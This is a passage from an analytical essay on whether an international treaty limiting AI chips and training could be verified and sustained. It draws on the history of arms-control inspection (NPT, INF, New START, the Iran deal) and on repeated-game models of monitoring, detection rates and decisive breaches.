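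All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They caution that their estimate of the smallest detectable site rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Scher and colleagues don't claim that satellites can find everything, and for smaller sites they rely more on sales records, informants and inspections of suspicious places. They expect registering clusters of 16 chips to take until the second year, although their treaty text allows 120 days.

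The treaty lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves, the host has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. In the meantime, officials from another member can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, enough to follow up good tips but not to search thousands of buildings.

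The approval rule is a larger weakness. The council must approve each inspection unanimously, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other country would have to decide how to respond without seeing the site.

Whistleblowers could report a site that would not show up in satellite images. The treaty would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations, along with their families. It would cancel any secrecy agreement that forbade such reports, provide anonymous channels and offer asylum. Members that punished a whistleblower would violate the treaty. Still, a person inside a secret project would have to get out of the country, or trust the government running the project to honor those promises.

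Small projects also have fewer potential informants. If each person who knew about a site had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project known to 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of being exposed that year. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 percent, well below the 50 percent chance of detection needed to deter a breach in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

The search would get easier if the controls on new chips held. Hidden projects could then use only chips they already had, and AI chips typically last just a few years. The hidden stock could still be dangerous if better algorithms made a small number of those chips sufficient before they wore out.

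## Did better inspection make arms-control treaties last?

Finding every AI chip would help a treaty last only if governments kept complying when they could see that others were complying. A century of treaties on other weapons lets us check this, since their inspections ranged from none to foreign monitors living outside a missile factory. The record is not encouraging. Several of the best-inspected agreements have ended, while the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, is still in force even though the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale.

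| Agreement | In effect | How parties checked compliance | Main known breaches | How it ended, or where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | 1923–1936 | Each power reported its own ships | Overweight cruisers | Japan left, demanding equality with Britain and the United States |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since 1970 | IAEA inspections, with wider access in many countries since the 1990s | Secret programs in Iraq, Libya, Syria and elsewhere | In force; North Korea left in 2003 |
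| SALT I interim agreement on missiles | 1972–1977 | Satellites | Disputed use of old missile sites | Expired on schedule |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | No inspections | Large secret Soviet program | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Inspections until 2001, then satellites and other intelligence | Russian cruise missile | The United States left, citing the missile |
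| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Inspections of declared stockpiles and chemical plants | Syrian chemical attacks | In force |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 328 inspections, none after March 2020 | Russia's refusal of inspections from 2022 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty then expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | From 2016 | IAEA inspections, daily at some sites | Iran exceeded the limits from 2019, after the American exit | The United States left in 2018, calling the terms too weak |

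Membership and duration, rather than inspection, explain part of this pattern. The three treaties that survived have nearly every country as a member and no end date. Such a treaty can continue when one country leaves, but a treaty between two powers ends when either of them leaves.

### Breaches that nobody caught in time

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its germ-weapons program, hiding much of it inside a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a leak, but they had no right to visit the laboratory, and Western governments learned the scale of the program only when one of its scientists defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992. The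 convention's members later negotiated for years over an inspection agreement, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

The NPT had inspectors, but their standard checks missed secret facilities. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared how well different inspection systems had caught violations. The standard NPT system checks the nuclear material that a country declares. Inspectors count containers, weigh them and analyze samples, aiming for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Baker found no case of a country even trying to divert a significant quantity from a site under these checks. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, which the standard inspections missed.

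Iraq came closest to building a bomb, working partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other governments discovered how far it had got only after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War. The negotiators who designed the inspection system around 1970 had assumed that spies would find any secret plant, that few countries could build one, and that no government would let inspectors roam.

After Iraq, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors request access to almost any location in a country and take samples there. Baker concludes that the strongest widely used system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most countries under the Additional Protocol have shown no sign of wanting a bomb. Baker calls the protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work. The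 IAEA is also slow to rule out such work. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there were undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 countries with both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

Even so, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea, the only country to leave the treaty, tested its first bomb afterward.

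### Breaches that were found but not remedied

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed more than 2,600 of them. For 13 years each could inspect the other's missile sites and keep 30 monitors living beside a missile plant in the other country. These rights lapsed in 2001, and Russia began testing a new cruise missile later that decade.

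In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had disguised its missile tests. Russia first fired a missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was not meant for use on land. It then fired the same missile over short distances from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could look legal, but together they let Russia develop a banned weapon. Russia denied any violation.

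The timing suggests that inspections might have deterred Russia, but they covered only declared sites and might have missed the new missile. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was good enough without them. He says the United States raised the issue about five years after development began and at least two years before testing was complete. About five years after the first accusations, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet Union's pre-treaty total of intermediate-range missiles.

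Detecting the missile did not make Russia give it up. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. The Trump administration left in 2019. By then Russia had deployed the missile, and the new administration also disliked the treaty because it left China free to build the same weapons. Arbatov (2018) observed that the United States thought the treaty mattered more for its allies' security than for its own. The two administrations agreed that Russia had broken the treaty but responded in opposite ways, and inspection could not have prevented that difference.

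Syria is a worse case because its violation killed people. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the convention's inspectorate blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. The convention still did very well at its main task, which was to get chemical weapons destroyed. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all those they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, under inspection.

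Exposing a violation has sometimes led a government to correct it. In 1983 American satellites spotted a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. The treaty gave inspectors no right to visit, and the Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted the breach and agreed to tear the radar down. The United States had kept the treaty while pressing its complaint, and by 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, cared more about better relations than about keeping the radar.

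### Leaving a treaty that the other side was keeping

The Iran deal shows most clearly that verified compliance is not enough to make an agreement last. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA monitored its centrifuge production, uranium mines and enrichment plants, and a UN commission had to approve its nuclear-related imports. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump still withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. Better inspection could not have met these objections, because they concerned the deal's terms rather than Iran's compliance.

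Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. It then exceeded them openly and in steps, while the IAEA reported on its progress.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020, during the pandemic. The United States had found Russia in compliance every year until 2022, when Russia refused to let inspections restart. Russia suspended its participation on February 21, 2023, but kept to the warhead limits, according to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank. President Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites while helping Ukraine attack Russia's bomber bases. His complaint expresses the fear that Coe and Vaynman think keeps states from accepting inspection in the first place.

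START I, an earlier treaty signed in 1991, had provided for this. It let either side suspend nearly all inspection while dispersing its nuclear forces in a crisis, since neither would let the other track weapons whose survival depended on being hard to find. Even very thorough inspection could therefore stop almost entirely when the two sides trusted each other least.

New START's text allowed only one extension, which the parties used in 2021, so the treaty expired in February 2026. Putin had proposed keeping its central limits for another year. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, Trump declined and said he wanted a new format that included China. By then, Russia had apparently kept to the limits for almost six years without inspections, though without them the United States could not directly count the warheads on Russian missiles.

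The Washington naval treaty ended for a similar reason. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan had grown stronger and wanted equality. When the other two refused, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and two years later it was free to build as it liked. Italy and Japan had also built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed and reported false weights, but this cheating did not end the treaty.

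The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defenses against countries such as North Korea, not because it had caught Russia cheating.

In several of these cases, the balance of power had shifted since the parties agreed on the terms. Japan thought its ratio was too low for a country of its strength, and American officials thought treaties with Russia alone no longer made sense as China built up its forces. This resembles Powell's commitment problem, in which a deal fails because the balance of power changes. Inspectors can measure the change, but they can't make either side accept terms that no longer reflect the balance.

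SALT I is a milder case, because its framers expected the terms to go out of date. It froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years while the two countries negotiated a better agreement. Soviet negotiators had rejected inspections for fear of espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites. After the agreement expired in 1977, both governments said they would keep complying with it. The United States dropped that policy in 1986, when President Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of several arms-control violations.

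### What the statistical studies measure

Eight agreements are too few to answer this question, and larger datasets have problems too. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research center at Uppsala University, analyzed 128 arms-control agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), written in a two-day research sprint, uses the center's data to score the inspection arrangements of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, giving the most weight to the number of inspection methods and inspectors' level of access. The other four are whether inspections happen automatically, how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover, whether the inspectors are independent, and the agreement's provisions for satellites and similar remote methods.

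More dangerous weapons get stricter inspection on average, by about 14 points, but the team found many exceptions, which it attributes to politics. The highest scores went mostly to treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar power to insist on them.

We can compare the eight scores Wan and colleagues report with what happened to each agreement, though the researchers did not study how long agreements last.

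| Agreement | Inspection score | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 | Expired in 2009; New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START | 56.8 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | The United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | In force |
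| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 | In force |

The five treaties that scored highest on inspection have all expired or lost a major party, and the three that scored lowest are all intact. This doesn't show that inspection makes treaties fail, because Wan and colleagues picked these agreements for having the top scores or for not fitting the expected pattern. The Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where hardly anyone wanted to put them, so countries give up almost nothing by keeping it.

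The scores are also imperfect measures of inspection. New START merged START I's many kinds of inspection into two more thorough ones, which could lower a score that counts methods. It dropped the monitors at factory gates because they were expensive and not very useful. Its negotiators kept an exchange of missile-test data because some senators insisted on it, although the chief American negotiator thought it unnecessary. A method that added little could still raise the score.

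The largest study of how long agreements survive, Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, looks at legal form rather than inspection. It covers 7,966 American international agreements in force between 1982 and 2012. About 5 percent were treaties in the American legal sense, which need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The rest were executive agreements, which presidents can conclude more easily. Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement had a 15 percent chance of ending during the period if it was a treaty and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement.

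Nyarko's explanation is that a president who works to win over the Senate shows that the commitment is serious. If so, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be wider when the president has less support there. It was only slightly wider. A treaty's risk of ending at any given time was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's when support was low and 31 percent when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. The Iran deal, which President Obama never submitted to the Senate as a treaty, fits the general finding that treaties last longer.

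Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko counts every ending as a failure, although governments design many agreements to end. The United States and Taiwan kept up their food-aid cooperation through four short agreements concluded between the mid-1950s and 1967, changing the goods and quantities each time. Coffee producers also renegotiated their export quotas, in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39 to 31 percent over that time. African growers would probably not have accepted the original quotas forever, and Koremenos argues that the time limit made the deal possible. She also notes that Nyarko leaves out other features that could make commitments more reliable, including third-party monitoring.

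Her argument fits arms control well. START I and New START were separate treaties with end dates, but together they limited strategic weapons for most of three decades. A survival study would count two endings, but it matters more that no treaty followed New START.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 studies of whether the NPT changed what its members did. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In the most careful study, from 2016, Fuhrmann and Lupu compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member had a 1.14 percent chance. If those rates held for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point,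 compared with 11 percent of the members.

Governments choose whether to join a treaty, which makes its effect hard to measure. A government that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by signing, and its restraint will then look like an effect of the treaty. Another may want a bomb but sign under pressure and then have to accept inspectors. Both appear in the data as members without weapons, and the second has every reason to pose as the first. Fuhrmann and Lupu could match countries only on observable characteristics, though they found that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can both attract countries that already meant to comply and restrain them.

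None of these studies tests whether inspection itself makes an arms-control treaty last longer, and no published study appears to do so. Kuhn (2022) noted that little is known about what makes arms-control institutions resilient.

### Why inspected treaties can look fragile

Any such study would face the same selection problem, because governments insist on inspectors when they distrust each other and the stakes are high. Treaties made under those conditions would be fragile anyway.

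Suppose that 8 percent of treaties between bitter rivals fail each year without inspection and 5 percent fail with it, while 2 percent of treaties on minor matters fail each year without inspection. If only the rivals use inspectors, the inspected treaties will fail two and a half times as often as the rest, even though inspection has cut their failure rate by more than a third. The eight scores above could reflect the same difference in which treaties get inspected.

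The opposite bias can also occur. Inspection is expensive and intrusive, so governments may accept it only when they already want a deal very much. Such a deal might have lasted without inspectors, in which case crediting them would overstate the effect of inspection.

The 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads, which had no verification system of its own, shows why some governments do without inspection. American intelligence agencies did not think they could confidently verify Russian compliance after START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because keeping more warheads would cost too much. In a dataset, the treaty would look like a success without inspection, though cost was the main reason Russia complied.

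Some of the most relevant cases are missing from datasets of treaties because no treaty was signed. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Iraq and the United States failed to reach a deal because adequate inspection would have exposed too much. Technology that removed this danger might help most by making new agreements possible, but a study of how long existing agreements lasted would not measure that benefit.

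Following one treaty over time avoids some of these problems, because the parties stay the same. Russia's apparent restraint after New START inspections stopped suggests that it had reasons besides inspections to observe the limits. The INF breach came after inspections had ended, which suggests that inspections had helped prevent violations. But much else had changed in both cases, including relations between the United States and Russia.

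The nuclear test ban shows even more clearly that working monitoring does not guarantee commitment. The treaty's network of about 300 sensors monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Yet the treaty, which dates from 1996, has never taken effect. The Moscow Times (2026) recounts that the United States signed but never ratified it, that China is waiting for the United States, and that Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Monitoring may not catch everything, since American officials now allege that China conducted a secret test in 2020. But the holdouts still did not ratify when most of the system was built and working.

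### What carries over to AI

Baker reviewed this history and concluded, with qualifications, that countries could verify limits on training large AI models. For each likely obstacle, Baker looked for a nuclear treaty whose parties had accepted something at least as bad. Governments may not want to reveal where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Governments may also fear letting inspectors near secret equipment, but New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design.

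Costs also looked manageable. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly calculated that inspecting large data centers would cost about the same or less. Inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from a country's register and ask to see those chips, much as they now check containers of uranium.

All this depends on two preparations. First, engineers must develop affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing other secrets. Ansari's ratings suggest that these methods are still some way off.

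Governments should also start with a limited inspection system that can grow. The IAEA began with research reactors, later covered all declared nuclear sites, and started looking for secret ones in the 1990s. Countries came to accept short-notice visits that they would once have seen as violating their sovereignty. The IAEA could make some improvements quickly under its existing powers, but those that each country had to ratify took years and still don't apply everywhere. An AI treaty should therefore give its inspectors broad powers from the beginning, even if they use few of them at first.

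Rules for inspecting suspicious sites matter for the same reason. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested surprise "challenge" inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The test-ban treaty would require approval from 30 of its council's 51 members. The AI treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires unanimous approval, a much weaker rule. But a good rule is not enough. In the chemical convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection.

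Plans to find hidden data centers rely heavily on spies and informants, and the history also supports this approach. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the IAEA was acting mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers after the war. Inspectors were still useful, because other governments could dismiss an accusation from a rival's spies more easily than one from the IAEA.

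Detailed declarations help too, even when they are false, because inspectors can check them against other records. Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can block radiation, to line hospital treatment rooms. The shipping papers listed a different purpose, and Syria had canceled the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed its suspected reactor. A government hiding AI chips would likewise have to keep its story consistent with sales, shipping and electricity records.

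Baker is clear that the comparison has limits. One difference favors AI, since far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can supply uranium. The others are mostly unfavorable:

- Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, sometimes long afterward. A training run leaves nothing similar behind.
- Nuclear inspectors have never had to judge compliance by examining software or an AI model.
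- Governments negotiated nuclear inspection after seeing what the bombs did, while some of the dangers of AI were still speculative when Baker wrote in 2023.

It was also unclear how many sites inspectors would have to visit, or how much secret information they would need to see.

Governments also had time to fix the weaknesses in nuclear inspection. More than 20 years passed between the start of the NPT and the discovery of Iraq's program, and the Additional Protocol came several years after that. If governments waited for a similar near miss before giving an AI treaty's inspectors adequate powers, they might not get another chance to fix the problem.

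The IAEA sets the interval between inspections at one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. Critics say faster centrifuges have already made this schedule outdated. In AI, the corresponding time could shrink while a single treaty is in force, as it does in Gan's model.

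## Is perfect monitoring enough to sustain cooperation?

We can't isolate the effect of inspection from the treaty record, but in a model we can hold everything else fixed and assume that inspectors never miss a breach. The best-known result of this kind supports the AI proposals, since it shows that rivals can keep almost any worthwhile bargain without an enforcer, but it requires other conditions besides perfect observation.

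### What patient rivals can sustain

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that two players who face the same game repeatedly can sustain any outcome that gives each more than its guaranteed minimum. That minimum is what a player can secure however hard the other tries to hurt it. The game must have no known last round, each player must see what the other did, and both must care enough about the future. The outcome can then be sustained as an equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing only its own strategy.

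In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the guaranteed minimum is 1, because a power that always defects gets at least that. Mutual cooperation pays 2, so the theorem covers it. How patient the two powers must be depends on the punishment. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Keeping the agreement is worth 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − δ) in total. A breach brings 3 once and 1 in every later round, so the powers cooperate if

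2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version of the game with the same threshold, below which the players defect in every round of every equilibrium. A milder punishment demands more patience. If the powers return to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection, δ must be at least 0.62.

Patience in this sense also depends on how likely the relationship is to continue. A government might value next year at 95 percent of this year but see a 10 percent chance that the rivalry will be over by then and earlier actions will no longer matter. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. If it puts that chance at 50 percent, perhaps because it expects AI to settle the contest soon, its discount factor falls to 0.475 and the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

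Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both sides defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A treaty with an end date doesn't necessarily have this problem, because the parties will go on dealing with each other afterward. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that a little doubt about whether the other player is strictly rational can restore cooperation for most of a long game with a fixed end.

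With three or more players, somebody has to punish the cheat even when punishing lowers their own payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to give the punishers slightly better terms afterward, which requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently. In their counterexample, three players each pick one of two options, and all of them get 1 if the picks match and 0 if they don't. Two players could hold the third to 0 by picking differently from each other, but they would get 0 too, and nobody could reward them afterward without rewarding the cheat as well. No equilibrium of that game gives an average payoff below 1/4, even though the most a player can guarantee is 0. A treaty among many powers would need some way to compensate the members that lose by imposing sanctions.

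### What better monitoring adds

Now suppose that inspectors catch each breach with probability q and never accuse an innocent party. A breach still gains 1 today, but the loss of 1 in every later round follows only if they catch it. Cooperation then requires qδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

The powers need a discount factor of at least 0.91 to sustain cooperation if inspectors catch a tenth of breaches, but only 0.67 if they catch half. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent lowers the minimum from 0.53 to 0.50, so the last few percentage points add little.

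Very patient powers can sustain cooperation even when inspectors are unlikely to catch a breach. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 5.3 percent chance of catching each breach is enough. The earlier examples required a 50 percent chance because a single uncaught breach settled the contest. Here an uncaught breach gains the cheat 1 for a single round, and the cheat has to take the same risk again to gain more.

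Delay matters in a similar way. If a cheat collects 3 in each of L rounds before the other side responds, cooperation requires δ^L ≥ 1/2. With δ measured over a year, this gives:

| Time before the other side responds | Lowest annual discount factor at which both cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0002 |
| 6 months | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.71 |
| 5 years | 0.87 |
| 10 years | 0.93 |

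AI inspectors that reduced the delay from two years to a month could therefore deter even a government that cared almost nothing about next year. But according to the table, retaliation that came six and a half years late would still deter a government that values next year at 90 percent of this one. By Baker's account, the United States raised the issue of Russia's banned cruise missile about five years after development began, so slow detection alone probably doesn't explain that breach. Russia may have expected a response much milder than permanent retaliation.

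### When a breach can be decisive

All of this assumes that the injured side can still retaliate. Suppose instead that a breach succeeds decisively with probability p and then gives the winner 5 in every round forever. If it fails, both sides defect from then on and get 1. For very patient powers the single round of the breach hardly counts, so they compare an average of 5p + (1 − p) from breaching with the 2 they get by cooperating. They cooperate only if p is at most 1/4.

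Less patient powers cooperate only if a breach is less likely to succeed. If the breach also brings the usual 3 in the round when it happens, the exact condition for cooperation is δ ≥ 1/(2 − 4p). The threshold for δ is 0.63 when the breach has a 10 percent chance of success and 0.83 when it has a 20 percent chance. At 25 percent the threshold reaches 1, which no power that discounts the future can meet. A larger prize lowers the maximum p at which powers cooperate. If winning is worth 11 in every round, even very patient powers cooperate only when p is at most 10 percent, and if it is worth 101, only when p is at most 1 percent.

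These conditions don't include the chance of being detected, so a breach could still be worth trying even if everyone knew about it the moment it began. Inspection helps only if it gives warning early enough to stop the attempt, which lowers p. If an uninterrupted attempt would succeed 60 percent of the time, inspectors would have to give timely warning of about 58 percent of attempts to bring p down to 1/4.

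Patience can even make a power more willing to attack. Suppose that an attack has a 30 percent chance of success and leaves the attacker with 0 in the first round. After that, the attacker can expect an average of 2.2 per round, compared with 2 from cooperating. A power with a discount factor of 0.9 cooperates, because 0.9 × 2.2 is 1.98, just under 2, but a power with a discount factor of 0.95 attacks, because 0.95 × 2.2 is 2.09.

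Economists have found the same reversal in other conflicts. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017) models firms that can drive each other into permanent bankruptcy. Under some conditions, including a ban on new entrants, patient firms start a price war immediately and continue it until at most one is left. *When to Confront* (Sandroni and Urgun, 2018) shows that patience can lead to immediate confrontation because each side tries to move first to deny the other its options. Wiseman adds that the possibility of new entrants may help firms cooperate, but this would help little if a decisive lead in AI also let the winner block new rivals, as Bostrom's singleton could.

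### The same threats can hold up a bad bargain

Even when no breach can be decisive, the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. If each power expects the other to defect forever, its best response is to defect, so permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however good the inspectors are.

Very unequal bargains can also last. Suppose a public lottery lets A defect in 40 percent of rounds while B must cooperate in all of them. A averages 2.4 per round and B averages 1.2. If B ever refuses, both defect forever and B gets 1 per round, so B complies as long as its discount factor is at least 0.83. Perfect monitoring would help enforce the bargain, since A would notice at once if B stopped complying.

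Observing the players for a while may not reveal which equilibrium they are in, or even rule many out. Rasmusen (1992) showed that the theory places almost no restrictions on what players do over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. The payoffs in such a model are also those of the decision-makers, so a bargain that two governments find well worth keeping may be terrible for the people they rule.

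Patience does help with the choice between cooperating and defecting, though. Suppose a power is unsure whether its rival will start by cooperating and retaliate only if betrayed, or will always defect. With a discount factor of 0.9, the power does better to try cooperating if there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival is the first kind. With a discount factor of 0.6, that chance must be at least 67 percent. Powers that are only just patient enough to cooperate must therefore be fairly confident in each other before they start, and an inspector can't give them that confidence by reporting on what they have done so far.

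### When the signals are noisy

The theory can allow for inspectors' mistakes. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved that patient players can still sustain any outcome above their guaranteed minimums when they share only a noisy public signal of what everyone did. The main condition is that no breach by one player looks statistically the same as a breach by another. If a sensor could detect an illegal training run but not whose it was, the parties could deter cheating only by punishing everyone, and every false alarm would waste some of the gains from cooperating. If the signal identifies a likely violator, they can instead move benefits from that party to the others, which wastes much less.

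Harsh, automatic punishment works badly when signals are noisy. Suppose that each round produces a public signal about each of two players, that each signal is wrong 10 percent of the time, and that any bad signal triggers permanent mutual defection. Two honest players have a 19 percent chance of triggering it in each round. With a discount factor of 0.9, they keep only 37 percent of what cooperation would gain them over mutual defection. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent would raise that to 85 percent, so parties that have committed to such a rule benefit greatly from accurate inspectors.

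Changing the punishment rule can help even more. In the game that Aoyagi and colleagues used for the experiment described below, cheating is less tempting than with the standard payoffs. With the same unreliable signals, a 5.5 percent chance of punishment after each bad signal would still deter cheating, and the players would keep about 91 percent of the gain. Anyone designing an AI to punish breaches automatically would have to decide how often it should ignore a bad signal.

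Patience has limits as a substitute for good signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that a player's average gain from cheating, in any equilibrium, can be no larger than

√[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff]

where detectability measures how much cheating changes the odds of each signal. Take an inspection system that raises an alarm in 55 percent of rounds when a power cheats and in 50 percent when it doesn't. With the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound rules out any cooperation. At 0.99, two powers that cooperate equally often could do so in at most about 83 percent of rounds. Cooperation in every round is out of reach however patient they are, because payoffs that never vary can't punish anyone, though very patient powers can come close. The bound holds even if a neutral mediator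 collects every signal and privately tells each player what to do, so an AI in that role could not get around it.

Cooperation among more parties requires more monitoring. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) varies the number of players, their patience and the information from monitoring together. If patience stays the same, the information has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of players, or they act almost as if they had no future together. Random audits that are equally likely to inspect each player come close to the best that any monitoring system can do.

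### When seeing more makes cheating easier

More information can also help a power choose when to cheat. Suppose a breach gains 0 in half of all rounds and 2 in the rest, depending on whether the rival's defenses are down. A power that can't tell which rounds are which expects to gain 1, as before, and cooperates if its discount factor is at least 1/2. If inspection reveals when the rival is vulnerable, the power can wait for a round in which cheating gains 2, and deterring it then requires a discount factor of at least 2/3.

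*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) shows when this effect matters most. In its model, each firm in a price-fixing cartel agrees to stay out of the others' home markets. A firm can always tell when a rival has entered its own market, and it can set its own price without knowing about the other markets. Extra information about its rivals' prices and sales therefore doesn't help it detect cheating or set its price, but it does show which market would be the most profitable to invade. Under these conditions, firms that know more about each other must be more patient to keep the agreement.

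Several real cartels hid their members' figures from one another. In one that sold a type of graphite, the firms passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its own sales, so that they saw only the total. Others reported to an intermediary that returned only industry-wide figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky say other explanations for this secrecy are possible and describe their statistical evidence as weak. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied a bidding ring that hid the planned winning bid from the designated losers when it worried about defection. A loser who wanted to cheat then had to guess how low to bid, and might break the agreement without winning the contract.

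Sugaya and Wolitzky find that less information is not always better. When entry is hard to detect, an intermediate level of openness can support cooperation best, because firms miss breaches if they see too little and can plan better ones if they see too much. They also point to an older result that more accurate signals never hurt when all players see the same signals and act on nothing else, since the players can agree to ignore any detail they don't want. That reasoning doesn't extend to private information, because nobody can check whether a rival is ignoring it.

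This supports treaty inspections that report only whether a party is complying, such as the zero-knowledge warhead tests. Coe and Vaynman worry that inspectors will learn lasting secrets, such as missile locations. The cartel research suggests that even information that soon goes out of date can be dangerous if it shows when a party would gain most from a breach.

### How people play when they can't be sure

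*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) tested how much monitoring matters to real people. At New York University, 206 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. A computer paired them at random, and each game had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9. Games lasted about ten rounds on average, and then everyone got a new partner.

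One group saw exactly what their partners did. In the other two groups, the computer reported each choice wrongly 10 percent of the time. Players in the "public" group saw the reports about both players, while those in the "private" group saw only the report about their partner. In all three groups, players earned an average of 42.2 points each when both cooperated and 19.8 each when both defected. When only one defected, the defector got 50.2 and the cooperator got 11.8. With these payoffs and perfect monitoring, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation at any discount factor above about 0.26, so the players had far more reason to cooperate than the minimum needed.

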